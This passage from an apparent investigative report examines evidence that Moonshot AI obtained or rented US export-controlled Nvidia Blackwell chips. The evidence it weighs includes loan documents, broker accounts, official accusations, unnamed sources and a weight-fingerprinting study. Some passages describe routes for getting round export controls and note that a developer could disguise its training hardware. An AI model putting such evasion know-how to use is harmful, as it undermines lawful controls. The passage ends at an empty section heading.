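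The purchase is harder to explain, because Lingmeixin borrowed only 6.25 million yuan per server, which was not enough to buy one in August. To buy all 32, it would have needed at least another 184 million yuan at the price for servers in stock, or another 90 million at the price for later delivery. Part of this could have come from a deposit by its customer or credit from the drinks company. Lingmeixin may also have had the money itself, though that would be a large sum for a drone distributor. Or it may have agreed on a price in the spring, when a server cost about 6.25 million yuan. In that case, the loan would have covered nearly the whole purchase, and the servers would have doubled in value before the bank paid out.

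The three amounts are compatible if the rent covers several years and Lingmeixin either had other money or bought early. The price it paid the drinks company would show which of those two is true, but neither account of the documents includes that price.

### The brokers in Shenzhen

In August a trader named Zhou Zijie flew from Nanjing to Shenzhen to look for B300 servers, because 1,000 were rumoured to be in stock there. Caijing follows him through the next two months. On his third day he heard that the owners of some servers were staying at a hotel, where he found forty or fifty people in the lobby and the street outside, all brokers like him. After more than two hours, three of the owners' employees came out with beer and snacks, sat by the road and, Zhou said, looked at the brokers as if they were monkeys.

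Zhou came closest to a deal with a woman who said she had one server in stock. The owner would sell it only to a buyer who also ordered eight more for later delivery, and the talks failed. Zhou had hoped for a commission of about $5,000 per server, but by October he had not sold any.

Often, neither the servers nor the buyers were real. When Zhou asked one buyer for proof of funds, the man sent false bank statements. Another, who claimed to represent a local fire protection association, stopped answering when Zhou asked for it. Large companies that wanted servers refused to provide proof of funds because too many brokers had already wasted their time.

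People in the industry told Leiphone of at least three or four false offers in which the supposed seller asked for proof of funds and company documents to collect information about important Chinese companies' finances, purchases and computing plans. Such documents would help anyone who wanted to invent a customer for a loan application, although nobody has reported that Moonshot's were among those collected.

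The servers existed, but there were fewer than the rumours suggested. On 3 September another broker visited three warehouses in Hong Kong and counted at least four B300 servers, eight with H100 chips and more than ten with H200s. He worked for several days on a sale of AMD servers, which also fall under US export controls, but earned nothing when a trading company took over the deal. In an earlier deal for memory chips worth more than 8 million yuan, a middleman emptied the account that held the buyer's money and left Hong Kong.

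Many of the newcomers had no background in computing. Caijing mentions restaurant owners, gold dealers, bitcoin miners and people who had run beauty salons, so a Maotai seller supplying servers to a drone distributor is not especially unusual. Many Chinese technology companies did not want Nvidia servers on their own books because they feared US sanctions, according to Pan and colleagues. Renting from a small, little-known owner keeps the servers off the customer's books.

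Larger companies, however, were becoming less cautious. In June, Leiphone reported that big internet companies had started signing contracts directly instead of hiding behind middlemen. One in eastern China had bought more than 2,000 B300 servers, and another in the north had bought between 1,000 and 2,000. By August, a company in eastern China was trying to buy perhaps 10,000, and it had told some suppliers to serve it first and limit their sales to a rival. Compared with these orders, 32 servers is a small number. A start-up that needed capacity quickly may have had to take what small owners could offer.

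### What a high price is evidence of

A price several times the American one is good evidence of scarcity, since buyers would not pay it if they could easily get the same server for less. The price also includes payment for risk, because sellers can lose their goods or face prosecution, and buyers get a machine without support from the manufacturer, as Nvidia pointed out in its reply to Reuters in April. The price alone is not enough to determine how much of the premium comes from scarcity and how much from risk. After Liaw's prosecution, for example, fewer servers may have reached China, or the same number may have come from sellers who wanted more money for the risk. The premium has become part of the debate over whether the export controls work, and both sides can cite it.

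Most of the figures are also sellers' asking prices, which probably overstate what buyers paid in a market with so many false offers. Several newspapers and magazines found the same steep rise by talking to different traders, so the direction of the market is much more certain than the price on any one day. If the Moonshot documents are genuine, they are useful partly because they record a sum that a bank was willing to consider.

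A high price also doesn't show whether the servers in Qingyang had a licence, because a company that had imported B300 servers with US permission could have charged as much as everyone else. Such a company would have had little reason to sell through a drinks company, but that argument is based on who the parties were rather than on the price.

The 13.5 million yuan figure matches the market in August, which makes the documents slightly more credible. A figure of 3 million or 40 million would have been a clear sign that something was wrong. But brokers were posting prices in online chat groups every day, so somebody who invented the contract could easily have picked a realistic number.

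The rise in prices gave suppliers a reason not to deliver. Zhou told Caijing that the servers on sale in Shenzhen were there because their owners had broken earlier contracts. The magazine saw one contract with penalties of 5% for late delivery and 30% for selling the goods to another buyer. Under such terms, a supplier who had promised a server for 9.06 million yuan in early August could have paid the larger penalty in September, sold the server for 15 million and still earned 3.2 million more than by keeping the promise, or about 100 million more on 32 servers. Lingmeixin had a similar incentive once it had the servers, because by October it could have sold each one immediately for 17 million yuan instead of collecting 13.5 million from Moonshot over several years. The bank's claim on the servers would have made a sale difficult.

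## What officials and unnamed sources say about Moonshot's other Nvidia chips

Several people had linked Moonshot to restricted Nvidia chips before Bloomberg reported on Qingyang. In July 2026 a White House official publicly accused the company of acquiring them, and between July and November unnamed people told journalists about deals much larger than 32 servers. Nobody published documents to support these accounts, so their credibility depends on who the sources were and how they could have known.

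### The White House accusation

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X on 22 July that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models. Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 a few days earlier. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes the post.

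Kratsios said Moonshot acquired servers, which suggests that it, or somebody acting for it, bought hardware. He also said it accessed chips in Thailand, which may only mean that it rented them. US law did not restrict that at the time, according to Hess. Kratsios did not say where the acquired servers were. Quartz (2026) placed them in Thailand too, in which case he may have been describing the same machines twice. If the acquired servers were in China, Moonshot had Blackwell hardware there before the Qingyang contract. He almost certainly did not mean the Qingyang servers, because Lingmeixin signed the loan to buy those on 4 August, almost two weeks after his post.

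A purchase in Thailand would also have concerned US officials. ChinaTechNews.com reported that Trump officials had spent months examining whether companies were shipping advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad, and that a memo in May reaffirmed the ban on selling Blackwell chips to Chinese companies.

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Kratsios called that legitimate, but said Moonshot had built an internal platform to distil American models on a large scale and had switched between methods of access to avoid detection.

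The two accusations are connected because distillation, or training on a rival model's answers, lets a developer reach a given level of quality with less computing. The more K3's quality comes from distilling Fable, the weaker it is as evidence of how many chips Moonshot had. Moonshot still needed chips, however, to train a very large model.

Kratsios published no evidence for either accusation, and CyberScoop noted that he did not explain how the government had learned of the distillation. He may have had good reasons for withholding this, since the information could have come from intelligence agencies or American companies' private records. But he wrote only that Moonshot had "likely" used the GB300s for training, so the government apparently did not know for certain how they had been used.

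### How Moonshot and others replied

Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on the day of the post. A day later, Moonshot employee Randy Xian gave the first answer from inside the company. He wrote on X that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes his post and outside researchers who called the accusations "political" and "reckless". The researchers also argued that copyright does not protect a model's output, so using it would not be intellectual property theft.

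Xian's argument has two weaknesses. Acharya and Chiacu (2026) reported for Reuters that the US government had forced the withdrawal of Fable about a month before K3's launch, so some customers must have had access to it before 1 July. Moonshot also did not need Fable from the start of training. A developer can use a rival model's answers in the last stage, when it refines a nearly finished model on examples of good work, which takes much less time than the main training run. A few weeks would still limit how much Moonshot could have collected and used. Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing allowed Moonshot to use Fable in this way.

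By late August, Moonshot had denied that K3's performance came from distillation, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). The denial could be true even if Moonshot had distilled Fable a little, and it doesn't cover the GB300s.

Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, thanked Kratsios on X and described illicit distillation as "IP theft and industrial espionage", according to Nextgov's *White House accuses Chinese AI developer of IP theft* (2026). Anthropic competes with Moonshot. It also had reason to welcome the administration's support, because the Pentagon had blacklisted it in February in a dispute over access to its models. SiliconANGLE (2026) called Kratsios's remarks a rare case of White House support for the company.

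On distillation, though, Anthropic is a better source than Kratsios, because it can see how customers use its models. In February it said it had found more than 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models linked to Moonshot, Deutsche Welle reported. It said hundreds of fraudulent accounts had drawn on Claude's abilities in reasoning, programming, data analysis and computer use, among others. This makes the later accusation more believable, since it suggests that Moonshot had a habit of distilling Claude and the means to do it. But the exchanges took place months before Fable's release, so they cannot have supplied Fable's answers for training K3. A similar count of exchanges with Fable would be much stronger evidence than Kratsios's post.

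Anthropic had no comparable information about the chips. Nvidia might have, since it knows which manufacturers and cloud companies bought its GB300s. Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, spoke that week about policy instead, calling open models like Kimi "excellent" and arguing that shutting China out would only push it to build its own technology. Nvidia earns money when Chinese companies use its chips, whether directly or by renting them abroad, so his opinion is no surprise and has little bearing on whether Moonshot had GB300s. Thai customs records might show who had imported such hardware, but ChinaTechNews.com's report includes no response from the Thai authorities.

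The Chinese Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that the American accusations lack any evidence and ignore how soon the Chinese models appeared after the American ones. The ministry added that many US companies had distilled Chinese models, but it did not mention Nvidia chips. Beijing was itself restricting imports of those chips, so denying that Moonshot had any would have been awkward if the denial turned out to be false, and defending Moonshot's right to use them would have undercut Beijing's own policy.

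### Policy aims and what followed

Kratsios had been making a wider case against Chinese developers since April, when he signed a memorandum alleging "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. In it, he promised that the government would share information with American companies and consider ways to hold the culprits accountable, according to Just Security. That month the State Department also sent its diplomats a cable, seen by Reuters, telling them to draw attention to alleged theft by Chinese AI companies. The cable named Moonshot. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations against Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

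Officials were therefore watching Moonshot well before K3 came out, which is some reason to think they had gathered information about it. The accusation was also useful to them. The administration wanted to act against Chinese companies without restricting open-weight models in general, which American start-ups and researchers rely on. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) explains that separating legitimate distillation from theft could give it a basis for doing so. K3 had also just caused a fall in technology shares and embarrassed the American developers, so explaining its success by theft and banned chips suited the White House, whether or not the explanation was true.

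In the same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and additions to the Entity List would be "on the table" for Chinese firms whose distillation amounted to theft. Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would have required suppliers to get a special licence to export to it, but it already could not buy Blackwell chips. Financial sanctions would probably have hurt it more, because they could have kept American investors out of its planned share sale.

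These were still only threats by late August, according to China Money Network. Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of the revenue from K3, and the talks continued into September. They would probably have ended if the government had sanctioned Moonshot. In November, accounts of Moonshot's search for chips still attributed its difficulties to rules that applied to all Chinese companies, which suggests that the government had not sanctioned or listed it by then either.

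The Commerce Department was formally investigating whether Chinese companies had access to advanced American chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. The article describes a general inquiry, not a case against Moonshot.

### Blackwell servers at two Chinese companies

The same Tom's Hardware article, from the end of July, relays a report by The Information on how Moonshot trained K3. People with knowledge of the matter said that Moonshot had used Blackwell chips in the data centres of two Chinese companies, which had them despite US export controls and China's import restrictions. Neither company had enough chips to train K3, so Moonshot had to work out how to link eight-chip Blackwell servers across more than one data centre to train a single model.

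This account is the testimony most relevant to Qingyang, because the reported contract there is also for eight-chip Blackwell servers owned by a Chinese company. If The Information's sources are right, Moonshot had rented from such owners before. Lingmeixin was probably not one of the two companies, because it borrowed the money for its servers after K3 was finished. The detail about joining the servers also sounds like something an engineer would know and that would be missing from a rumour. But the sources are unnamed, and the article names neither company.

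The report said Moonshot relied on H20s for inference. Moonshot recommends at least 64 of them to run K3, and it put new subscribers on a waiting list when it ran short.

### The Alibaba cluster

On 31 July Rooprai summarised a Bloomberg report that Alibaba was providing Moonshot with about 20,000 Nvidia Hopper chips through its cloud. Bloomberg's sources said this cluster supplied a key portion of the computing power behind the Kimi models. Several of them said the chips were H200s, according to The Next Web. If so, the cluster had about 23 times the computing power of the 256 chips in Qingyang, measured by TPP.

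Alibaba told Reuters that the allegation about the supply of H200s was "completely groundless". The Next Web reported that Alibaba did not deny the arrangement as a whole and declined to say which chips were involved. Reuters could not confirm the report and could not reach Moonshot outside business hours.

The first H200s that both governments had approved reached Chinese companies only in August, so any that Moonshot was using in July must have been outside mainland China or have entered it without permission. The Next Web writes that the location of the cluster was unclear, and that Chinese cloud companies have sometimes rented restricted chips abroad from foreign owners and let customers in China use them. If Alibaba did this, it could truthfully say that it had supplied no H200s, because it would have supplied only access to chips that another company owned.

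A simpler explanation is that the sources named the wrong chip from the right generation, and that the cluster consists of H800s or H20s that Nvidia had sold legally in China. A cluster of H20s would also fit The Information's account of how Moonshot ran K3 for its users. It would be far less powerful than the same number of H200s, because an H20 has about 15% of an H200's speed in 8-bit arithmetic. By that measure, 20,000 H20s equal about 3,000 H200s. At 64 chips per copy, 20,000 H20s could run about 310 copies of K3.

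The Next Web goes further than Reuters, stating that Moonshot trained K3 on the Alibaba cluster. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Moonshot had to join servers across data centres. 20,000 H200s have as much 8-bit computing power as almost 9,000 Blackwell chips. With that much power in one place, Moonshot would have had little reason to assemble Blackwell servers from two other suppliers, unless the cluster was busy with existing customers or arrived too late. If the chips were H20s, the two claims would fit together, because Moonshot would have needed Blackwell for training and could have used Alibaba's chips mainly for inference.

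Bloomberg also reported that a person familiar with Moonshot confirmed the company had a channel for using Blackwell processors through Southeast Asia. The person did not specify whether Moonshot rented or bought them. Moonshot was looking for more of them to train its next model. Two days earlier, Chen (2026) had reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that this model, Kimi K4, would be significantly larger than K3.

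### Europe and Indonesia

By November Moonshot was also looking for Blackwell chips in Europe. Tom's Hardware cites a CNBC report that the company was in talks with at least one data centre there to lease clusters of 8,000 or more chips, mainly for inference. *Moonshot AI sucht laut CNBC Blackwell-Rechenleistung in Europa* (Dobler, 2026) also reports that Moonshot wanted to rent at least 8,000 Blackwell chips, and *Startup chinesa tenta contornar restrições dos EUA para acessar chips da Nvidia* (Antonelli, 2026) describes negotiations. None of the three articles mentions a signed contract, and all rely on the same CNBC report, so they do not confirm one another.

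The request was large relative to Moonshot's revenue. At $6.11 per chip-hour, the peak American rent for a B200 in May, 8,000 chips would cost about $430 million a year, while Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was $300 million in June. It must have expected much more revenue from K3 or planned to pay with investors' money. Companies also ask several suppliers for quotes and rent from one or none, so inquiries like these are better evidence of Moonshot's needs than of the chips it had.

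The $150 million Indonesian deal apparently went further, since Moonshot canceled it in the week that the United States announced its new rule. The Information attributed the news to two people. Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* identifies the chips as Blackwell Ultra, Nvidia's name for the B300 generation, which would make them the same kind of chip as those in Qingyang.

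Neither account gives the number of chips. At $6.11 an hour each, $150 million would rent about 2,800 for one year or 930 for three. Even 930 is more than three times the 256 in Qingyang. If the 432 million yuan in the financing documents is rent, $150 million is a little over twice the rent for those 256.

The cancellation does not necessarily show that Moonshot obeys US rules and would have avoided unlicensed chips in China. The owner of the Indonesian data centre may have insisted on ending the deal, because it needs Nvidia's support and future deliveries. The owner of the servers in Qingyang has much less to lose, since it already buys from traders and gets no support from Nvidia, so Moonshot could have kept that contract even if American law ended the Indonesian one.

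### The reported deals compared

| Reported deal | Place | Chip | Number or value | Stage reached | Kind of source | Moonshot's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired servers (July 2026) | Not clear | GB300 | Not given | Acquired | Named official, no evidence published | No comment on the chips |
| Access to chips (July) | Thailand | GB300 | Not given | In use, probably for training | Named official, no evidence published | No comment on the chips |
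| Servers at two Chinese companies (July) | China | Blackwell, eight per server | Not given | Used to train K3 | Unnamed people, The Information | None reported |
| Alibaba cluster (July) | Not clear | Hopper; sources say H200, Alibaba disputes this | About 20,000 chips | In use | Unnamed people, Bloomberg | Reuters could not reach it |
| Lingmeixin contract (August) | Qingyang, China | B300 | 32 servers; 432 million yuan ($64.8 million) | Reportedly signed | Financing documents, Bloomberg | Disputes the documents and denies any relationship with Lingmeixin |
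| European data centres (November) | Europe | Blackwell | 8,000 or more chips | Talks | Unnamed people, CNBC | None reported |
| Indonesian data centre (November) | Indonesia | Blackwell, reportedly Blackwell Ultra | $150 million | Agreed, then scrapped | Two unnamed people, The Information | None reported |

Qingyang is the smallest of the deals with a chip count. It is also the only deal that Moonshot is reported to have denied directly. Moonshot's silence about the others proves little, because most of them were lawful or arguably so, and a company preparing to sell shares may have seen no advantage in discussing its suppliers. The report of B300 servers in China was more serious, so Moonshot had a stronger reason to respond to it, whether or not it was true.

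### Comparing the official with the unnamed sources

Kratsios publicly made a specific claim, naming a company, a chip and a country. He has access to intelligence that journalists don't see, and he would lose credibility if the claim turned out to be invented. But others cannot easily find mistakes in a claim based on secret information, and he had a policy to promote. He also didn't say in his short post how many GB300 racks Moonshot had bought.

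The unnamed sources gave more useful detail, such as the number of Alibaba's chips and the value of the Indonesian deal. Journalists normally know who such sources are and can judge whether they had access to the information, but readers can't judge that or the sources' motives. Rooprai reported that some Alibaba employees were disappointed that Kimi had overtaken their company's Qwen models with similar resources. Such an employee might want people to know how much Alibaba's chips had helped Moonshot. A data centre company might want other customers to hear that demand for its clusters is strong.

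The accounts agree most on Southeast Asia. Kratsios named Thailand, Bloomberg's source close to Moonshot confirmed that the company had access to Blackwell chips in the region, and The Information's sources described a deal in Indonesia. Bloomberg's source spoke after Kratsios made his accusation public, so the accusation may have influenced that account. But someone close to the company would have had little reason to confirm an embarrassing claim if it were false. Moonshot has therefore quite likely used Blackwell chips in the region, though Kratsios is the only source for Thailand specifically.

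Accounts differ on where Moonshot trained K3. Kratsios said it likely used GB300s in Thailand, The Information pointed to eight-chip servers at two companies in China, and The Next Web pointed to Alibaba's Hopper chips. All three could be partly right, because a developer can use different machines for early experiments, the main training run and later refinement, but they cannot all be right about the main run. The Information's account is the most detailed, while The Next Web's goes further than Reuters' account of the same Bloomberg report.

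The claim that Moonshot acquired GB300 servers has the least support, since no other account describes a purchase. There is more support for the claim that it rented Blackwell chips inside China. The Information's sources described this in July, and the Qingyang documents, which Bloomberg obtained separately, record a similar contract in August. Testimony and loan papers can be wrong for different reasons, so each makes the other somewhat more believable. But the testimony is not evidence against forgery, the main weakness of the documents, because a forger who wanted a plausible customer for Blackwell servers in August could have read in July that Moonshot was renting them.

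## What the published models show about the chips behind them

On 12 November 2026, two days after Bloomberg's report, Will DePue published evidence about Moonshot's chips based on the weights, or parameters, that developers of open models publish. His analysis does not rely on loan papers or unnamed people. DePue is a former OpenAI researcher who leads Unemployment Labs, a non-profit research group. The group's *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group match Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies match Hopper.

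Moonshot made two of the six models, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1-Pro, which came out in November. Both match the GB200 or GB300, not the B300 servers in the reported contract.

### How a chip leaves a trace in a model

Every parameter needs a value before training starts, and developers usually use random-looking numbers. A program computes them from a single number called the seed, so the same seed and settings always give the same result. PyTorch, the software DePue examined, uses a generator called Philox for this, according to Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*.

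A GPU divides the job among many threads, which work in parallel and each produce their own list of numbers. On an imaginary chip with three threads, the first thread would put its numbers in positions 1, 4, 7 and so on. On a chip with four threads, it would put the same numbers in positions 1, 5, 9 and so on. The second number on its list would therefore land in position 4 on the three-thread chip and position 5 on the four-thread chip.

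Real chips differ in the same way. For a large job, PyTorch uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's streaming multiprocessors, or SMs, the processor cores that do the calculating. The number of SMs depends on the product:

| Chips | SMs | Threads | Moonshot models that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 | Kimi K2 and K2.5 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 | A small part of Kimi K2.7-Code |
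| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 | Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro |

B300 servers and GB300 racks contain the same type of chip, but Nvidia apparently enables four more SMs in the rack version. The method can distinguish a B300 from a GB300, but not a B200 from a B300 or a GB200 from a GB300.

Training then changes almost all of the starting values. A few hardly move, such as those for words that never appeared in the training text, and the rest keep a faint statistical relationship to their starting values. In the PyTorch forum thread *Load Pytorch weights and see what seed it was trained on*, a user asked about recovering a seed from a model's weights and was told it wouldn't be possible.

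DePue's group searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for the one that best reproduced the traces in the published weights. It then tested that combination, unchanged, on weights left out of the search. With so many attempts, some wrong combination will look good by luck. Unemployment Labs measures the strength of a match in sigma, the distance from ordinary random variation, and expects the luckiest wrong match to reach about 8. The best matches for all six models are far higher, between 49 and 1,385 sigma. For K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the group also confirmed the match on physical Blackwell chips.

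The main control was 24 models whose developers had publicly named their hardware, and the method's result matched the developer's statement every time. One of them was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, which matches 152 SMs, as K3 does, and whose technical report names the GB200 for one phase of training. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper rather than Blackwell. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on another type of AI chip, and the group found no Nvidia pattern in that model.

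DePue once worked for a competitor of Moonshot, but anyone can download the weights and repeat the search.

### Other explanations for the match

Developers often convert a finished model to a more compact number format, and Moonshot could have done this on Blackwell chips or for customers who use them. But conversion cannot explain the match, because it only rounds each number and leaves the starting values in the same positions. A model that began on Hopper chips would still match Hopper after conversion.

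K3's number format is also weak evidence of training on Blackwell chips, because Hopper chips can imitate it. Moonshot publishes the weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit format that Blackwell chips can calculate in directly and Hopper chips cannot. According to the launch post for K3 (Kimi, 2026), Moonshot used the format in training only from supervised fine-tuning onward, a late stage that refines the model on example answers. During this stage, the program rounds the weights to 4-bit values so that the model adapts to the lost precision. A Hopper chip can imitate this by rounding the numbers in software and calculating at a higher precision. Hopper chips can also run the finished model. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* compares K3's performance on the H200, a Hopper chip, with its performance on the B300. The possibility of imitation doesn't weaken DePue's argument, because he relied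 on the order of the starting values and not on the number format.

AMD's MI300X is harder to exclude. Its owner can configure it to use 148 or 152 processing units, and Owen writes that the researchers confirmed it then produces the same layouts as Blackwell. To tell the two manufacturers' chips apart, the researchers used tiny differences in how the chips perform one calculation. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they found 377 values where the Nvidia and AMD results differ. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 of them and AMD's in none. The same test was inconclusive for the other five models, including K3. The researchers still consider AMD very unlikely, because a developer would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way. Even if Moonshot had used the MI300X, that would not help it much, because the chip also falls under US export controls.

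Software can also reproduce Blackwell's layout on other chips, but Moonshot had no apparent reason to write special code to make K3 look like a product of restricted hardware. Now that the method is public, a developer with something to hide has a reason to disguise its hardware, for example by creating the starting values on an ordinary processor. A Hopper match in a future model will therefore be weaker evidence than it is today.

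Moonshot could have created K3's starting values on a few GB300s and trained the model on other chips. But a training program normally creates these values on the chips that will do the training, and in the 24 control cases the method found the hardware that the developer had named. Unemployment Labs concludes that the match supports training on Blackwell but doesn't prove it. News reports were less careful. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* calls the evidence strong and reports that the chips were used for training. According to Owen, TechCrunch also wrote that the developers had trained the models on them.

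Moonshot does not appear to have replied to the study in public.

### What Moonshot has published about its hardware

Moonshot was fairly open about Kimi K2 in 2025. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) gives the model's size as 1 trillion parameters and its training data as 15.5 trillion tokens. According to jianyuh's reading notes, *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), the training cluster consisted of H800s. DePue's result for K2 is consistent with H800s, but it would be the same for H100s, which needed a licence when the H800 did not.

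Moonshot has not disclosed the type or number of chips it used to train K3, the number of training tokens or the hours of computing. In 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, Tencent's technology news service lists these omissions and guesses that Moonshot had thousands of Hopper-class chips but no large installation of GB200 racks. DePue's result casts doubt on the guess about GB200 racks. Such omissions are common, however. Hugging Face's *ai hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no recoverable information about the chips behind more than 40% of the models it studied.

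The launch post mentions Nvidia H200s, which Moonshot used in some of its tests of how well K3 and its competitors could speed up kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU. This was a month before the first approved H200s reached Chinese companies, so these chips too were either outside mainland China or there without permission. A few chips would have been enough for such tests, so the post doesn't confirm that Alibaba was supplying thousands of them.

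### Where the result leaves the accounts of K3's training

Kratsios, the White House official, said in July that Moonshot had probably trained on GB300s in Thailand. K3's weights are consistent with that chip or the closely related GB200. They are not consistent with the claim that Moonshot trained K3 on Alibaba's Hopper cluster, unless it switched from one kind of chip to another while developing the model.

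The Information's report that Moonshot linked eight-chip Blackwell servers at two Chinese companies has a similar problem. Such servers contain B200s or B300s, so a model that began there should match 148 SMs instead of 152. Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot posted six weeks before K3, is built on older Hopper weights, but a small part of it does match 148. Moonshot therefore probably had some access to B200s or B300s by early June. The Information's sources may have been right about the servers but wrong about which model Moonshot started on them, or Moonshot may have used them for a later stage of K3.

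The weights do not reveal the chips' location, owner or licence. A GB300 in Thailand and one in Shanghai produce the same starting values. Both locations are possible, since the loan papers from Shanghai describe a GB300 rack and a server with GB200 chips in the city. Until the November 2026 rule, US controls depended on where a chip was shipped, not who used it, as the fund manager Stephen Wu points out in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

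### How long 256 chips would need to train K3

Unemployment Labs estimates that training K3 took 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months, though the number of chips could be anywhere from 1,000 to 8,000. Owen notes that the group has little confidence in these figures. But the same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. The 256 chips in the reported contract are about a tenth of the estimate for K3.

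They are an even smaller fraction of the roughly 20,000 Hopper chips that Bloomberg's sources said Alibaba was providing. The Alibaba cluster has about 34 times the 8-bit speed of the Qingyang servers if its chips are H200s, and about five times if they are H20s. The ratio for H200s is lower when measured by TPP, at 23, because TPP counts the B300's 4-bit speed.

A common rule of thumb gives the work needed to train a model:

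**operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Only the active parameters count. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its parameters belong to 896 separate "experts", and it uses only 16 of those for any one token. The estimate for 256 B300s rests on these assumptions:

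- K3 has 104 billion active parameters, the figure in the explainer from Tencent's news service.
- Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did K2. The real number is unknown and may well be higher.
- Each chip does 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second at its peak, and half as many at 16 bits.
- The chips achieve 35% of their peak on average, as DePue also assumes, and never stop for repairs.

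The work then comes to 6 × 104 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. At 8 bits, the 256 chips together do about 4.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, so the work takes 24 million seconds, or 278 days.

| Model and training data | Time at 8 bits | Time at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| K3, 15.5 trillion tokens | 9 months | 18 months |
| K3, 31 trillion tokens | 18 months | 3 years |
| K2, 15.5 trillion tokens | 3 months | 6 months |

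On 20,000 H200s, the first of these runs would take about eight days at 8 bits.

The assumptions about speed can be checked against the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a Korean model with 33 billion active parameters. Its developers budgeted about 70 days to train it on 512 B200s. The B300 is no faster than the B200 at 8 bits, so 256 B300s would need about 140 days. K3 has about three times as many active parameters, so training it on the same number of tokens would take them roughly 15 months. DePue's estimate of 3,000 chips for two months, or 2,000 for three, comes to 6,000 chip-months, which would take 256 chips almost two years.

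The 32 servers have 67 terabytes of memory between them, which would be enough to train K3. According to the Tencent explainer, that takes tens of terabytes. The servers' 256 chips could also train another model of K2's size in three to six months. But Moonshot could not keep up its current pace with them, because it released K3 a year after K2 and wants K4 to be significantly larger.

### How many users they could serve

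One B300 server has enough memory for a 4-bit copy of K3. The MXFP4 format adds a scaling factor for every 32 numbers, which increases the model's size from 1.4 terabytes to about 1.5. That leaves about 0.6 terabytes of the server's memory for users' conversations. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page for Dell customers lists a B300 server as compatible with the model. The 32 servers could therefore run up to 32 copies.

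Moonshot instead recommends at least 64 tightly linked chips, because a mixture-of-experts model runs more efficiently when its experts are spread over many chips. Moonshot could link the eight-chip servers in groups of eight over a slower, ordinary cluster network and run four large copies of the model instead of 32 small ones, but it would lose some of the efficiency gain. GB300 racks suit K3 better, so the B300 servers look more like capacity Moonshot could get quickly than its first choice.

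In August, SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) measured 6,083 tokens per second on each chip while every user received 50 per second. At that rate, 256 chips process almost 1.6 million tokens per second, or about 135 billion a day. They probably serve far fewer users at once than the 31,000 you get by dividing that rate by 50, because the total appears to include the text that users send as well as the answers, and the benchmark replays coding sessions with long inputs.

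These figures also help test whether the contract made commercial sense. Moonshot's lowest price is $0.30 per million tokens, for input its system has recently processed and stored. At that price, 135 billion tokens a day would bring in about $15 million a year. The 432 million yuan in the documents, if it is rent for three to five years, comes to between $13 million and $22 million a year. Moonshot charges ten times its lowest price for new input and fifty times for answers, so it could cover the rent even with the servers well below full load.

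Serving K3 thus fits the contract best in both size and timing, since demand was straining Moonshot's capacity that summer. Moonshot could also use the servers to train a finished model further. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) reports that Applied Compute, an American company, trained a coding agent from K3 in August. It describes full fine-tuning of the model as putting extraordinary stress on training, communication and storage systems, but such work needs far fewer tokens than training a model from scratch.

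Moonshot may have done the same for K3.1-Pro. It has the same seed as K3, so it is probably K3 with further training. If Moonshot did that training in Qingyang, the weights would still match a GB200 or GB300, because the starting values came from K3. Training in Qingyang would produce weights that match 148 SMs only if Moonshot started a new model there, and a new model started on rented B300s in Indonesia would also match 148 SMs.

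## How many restricted chips reach China and whether the controls work

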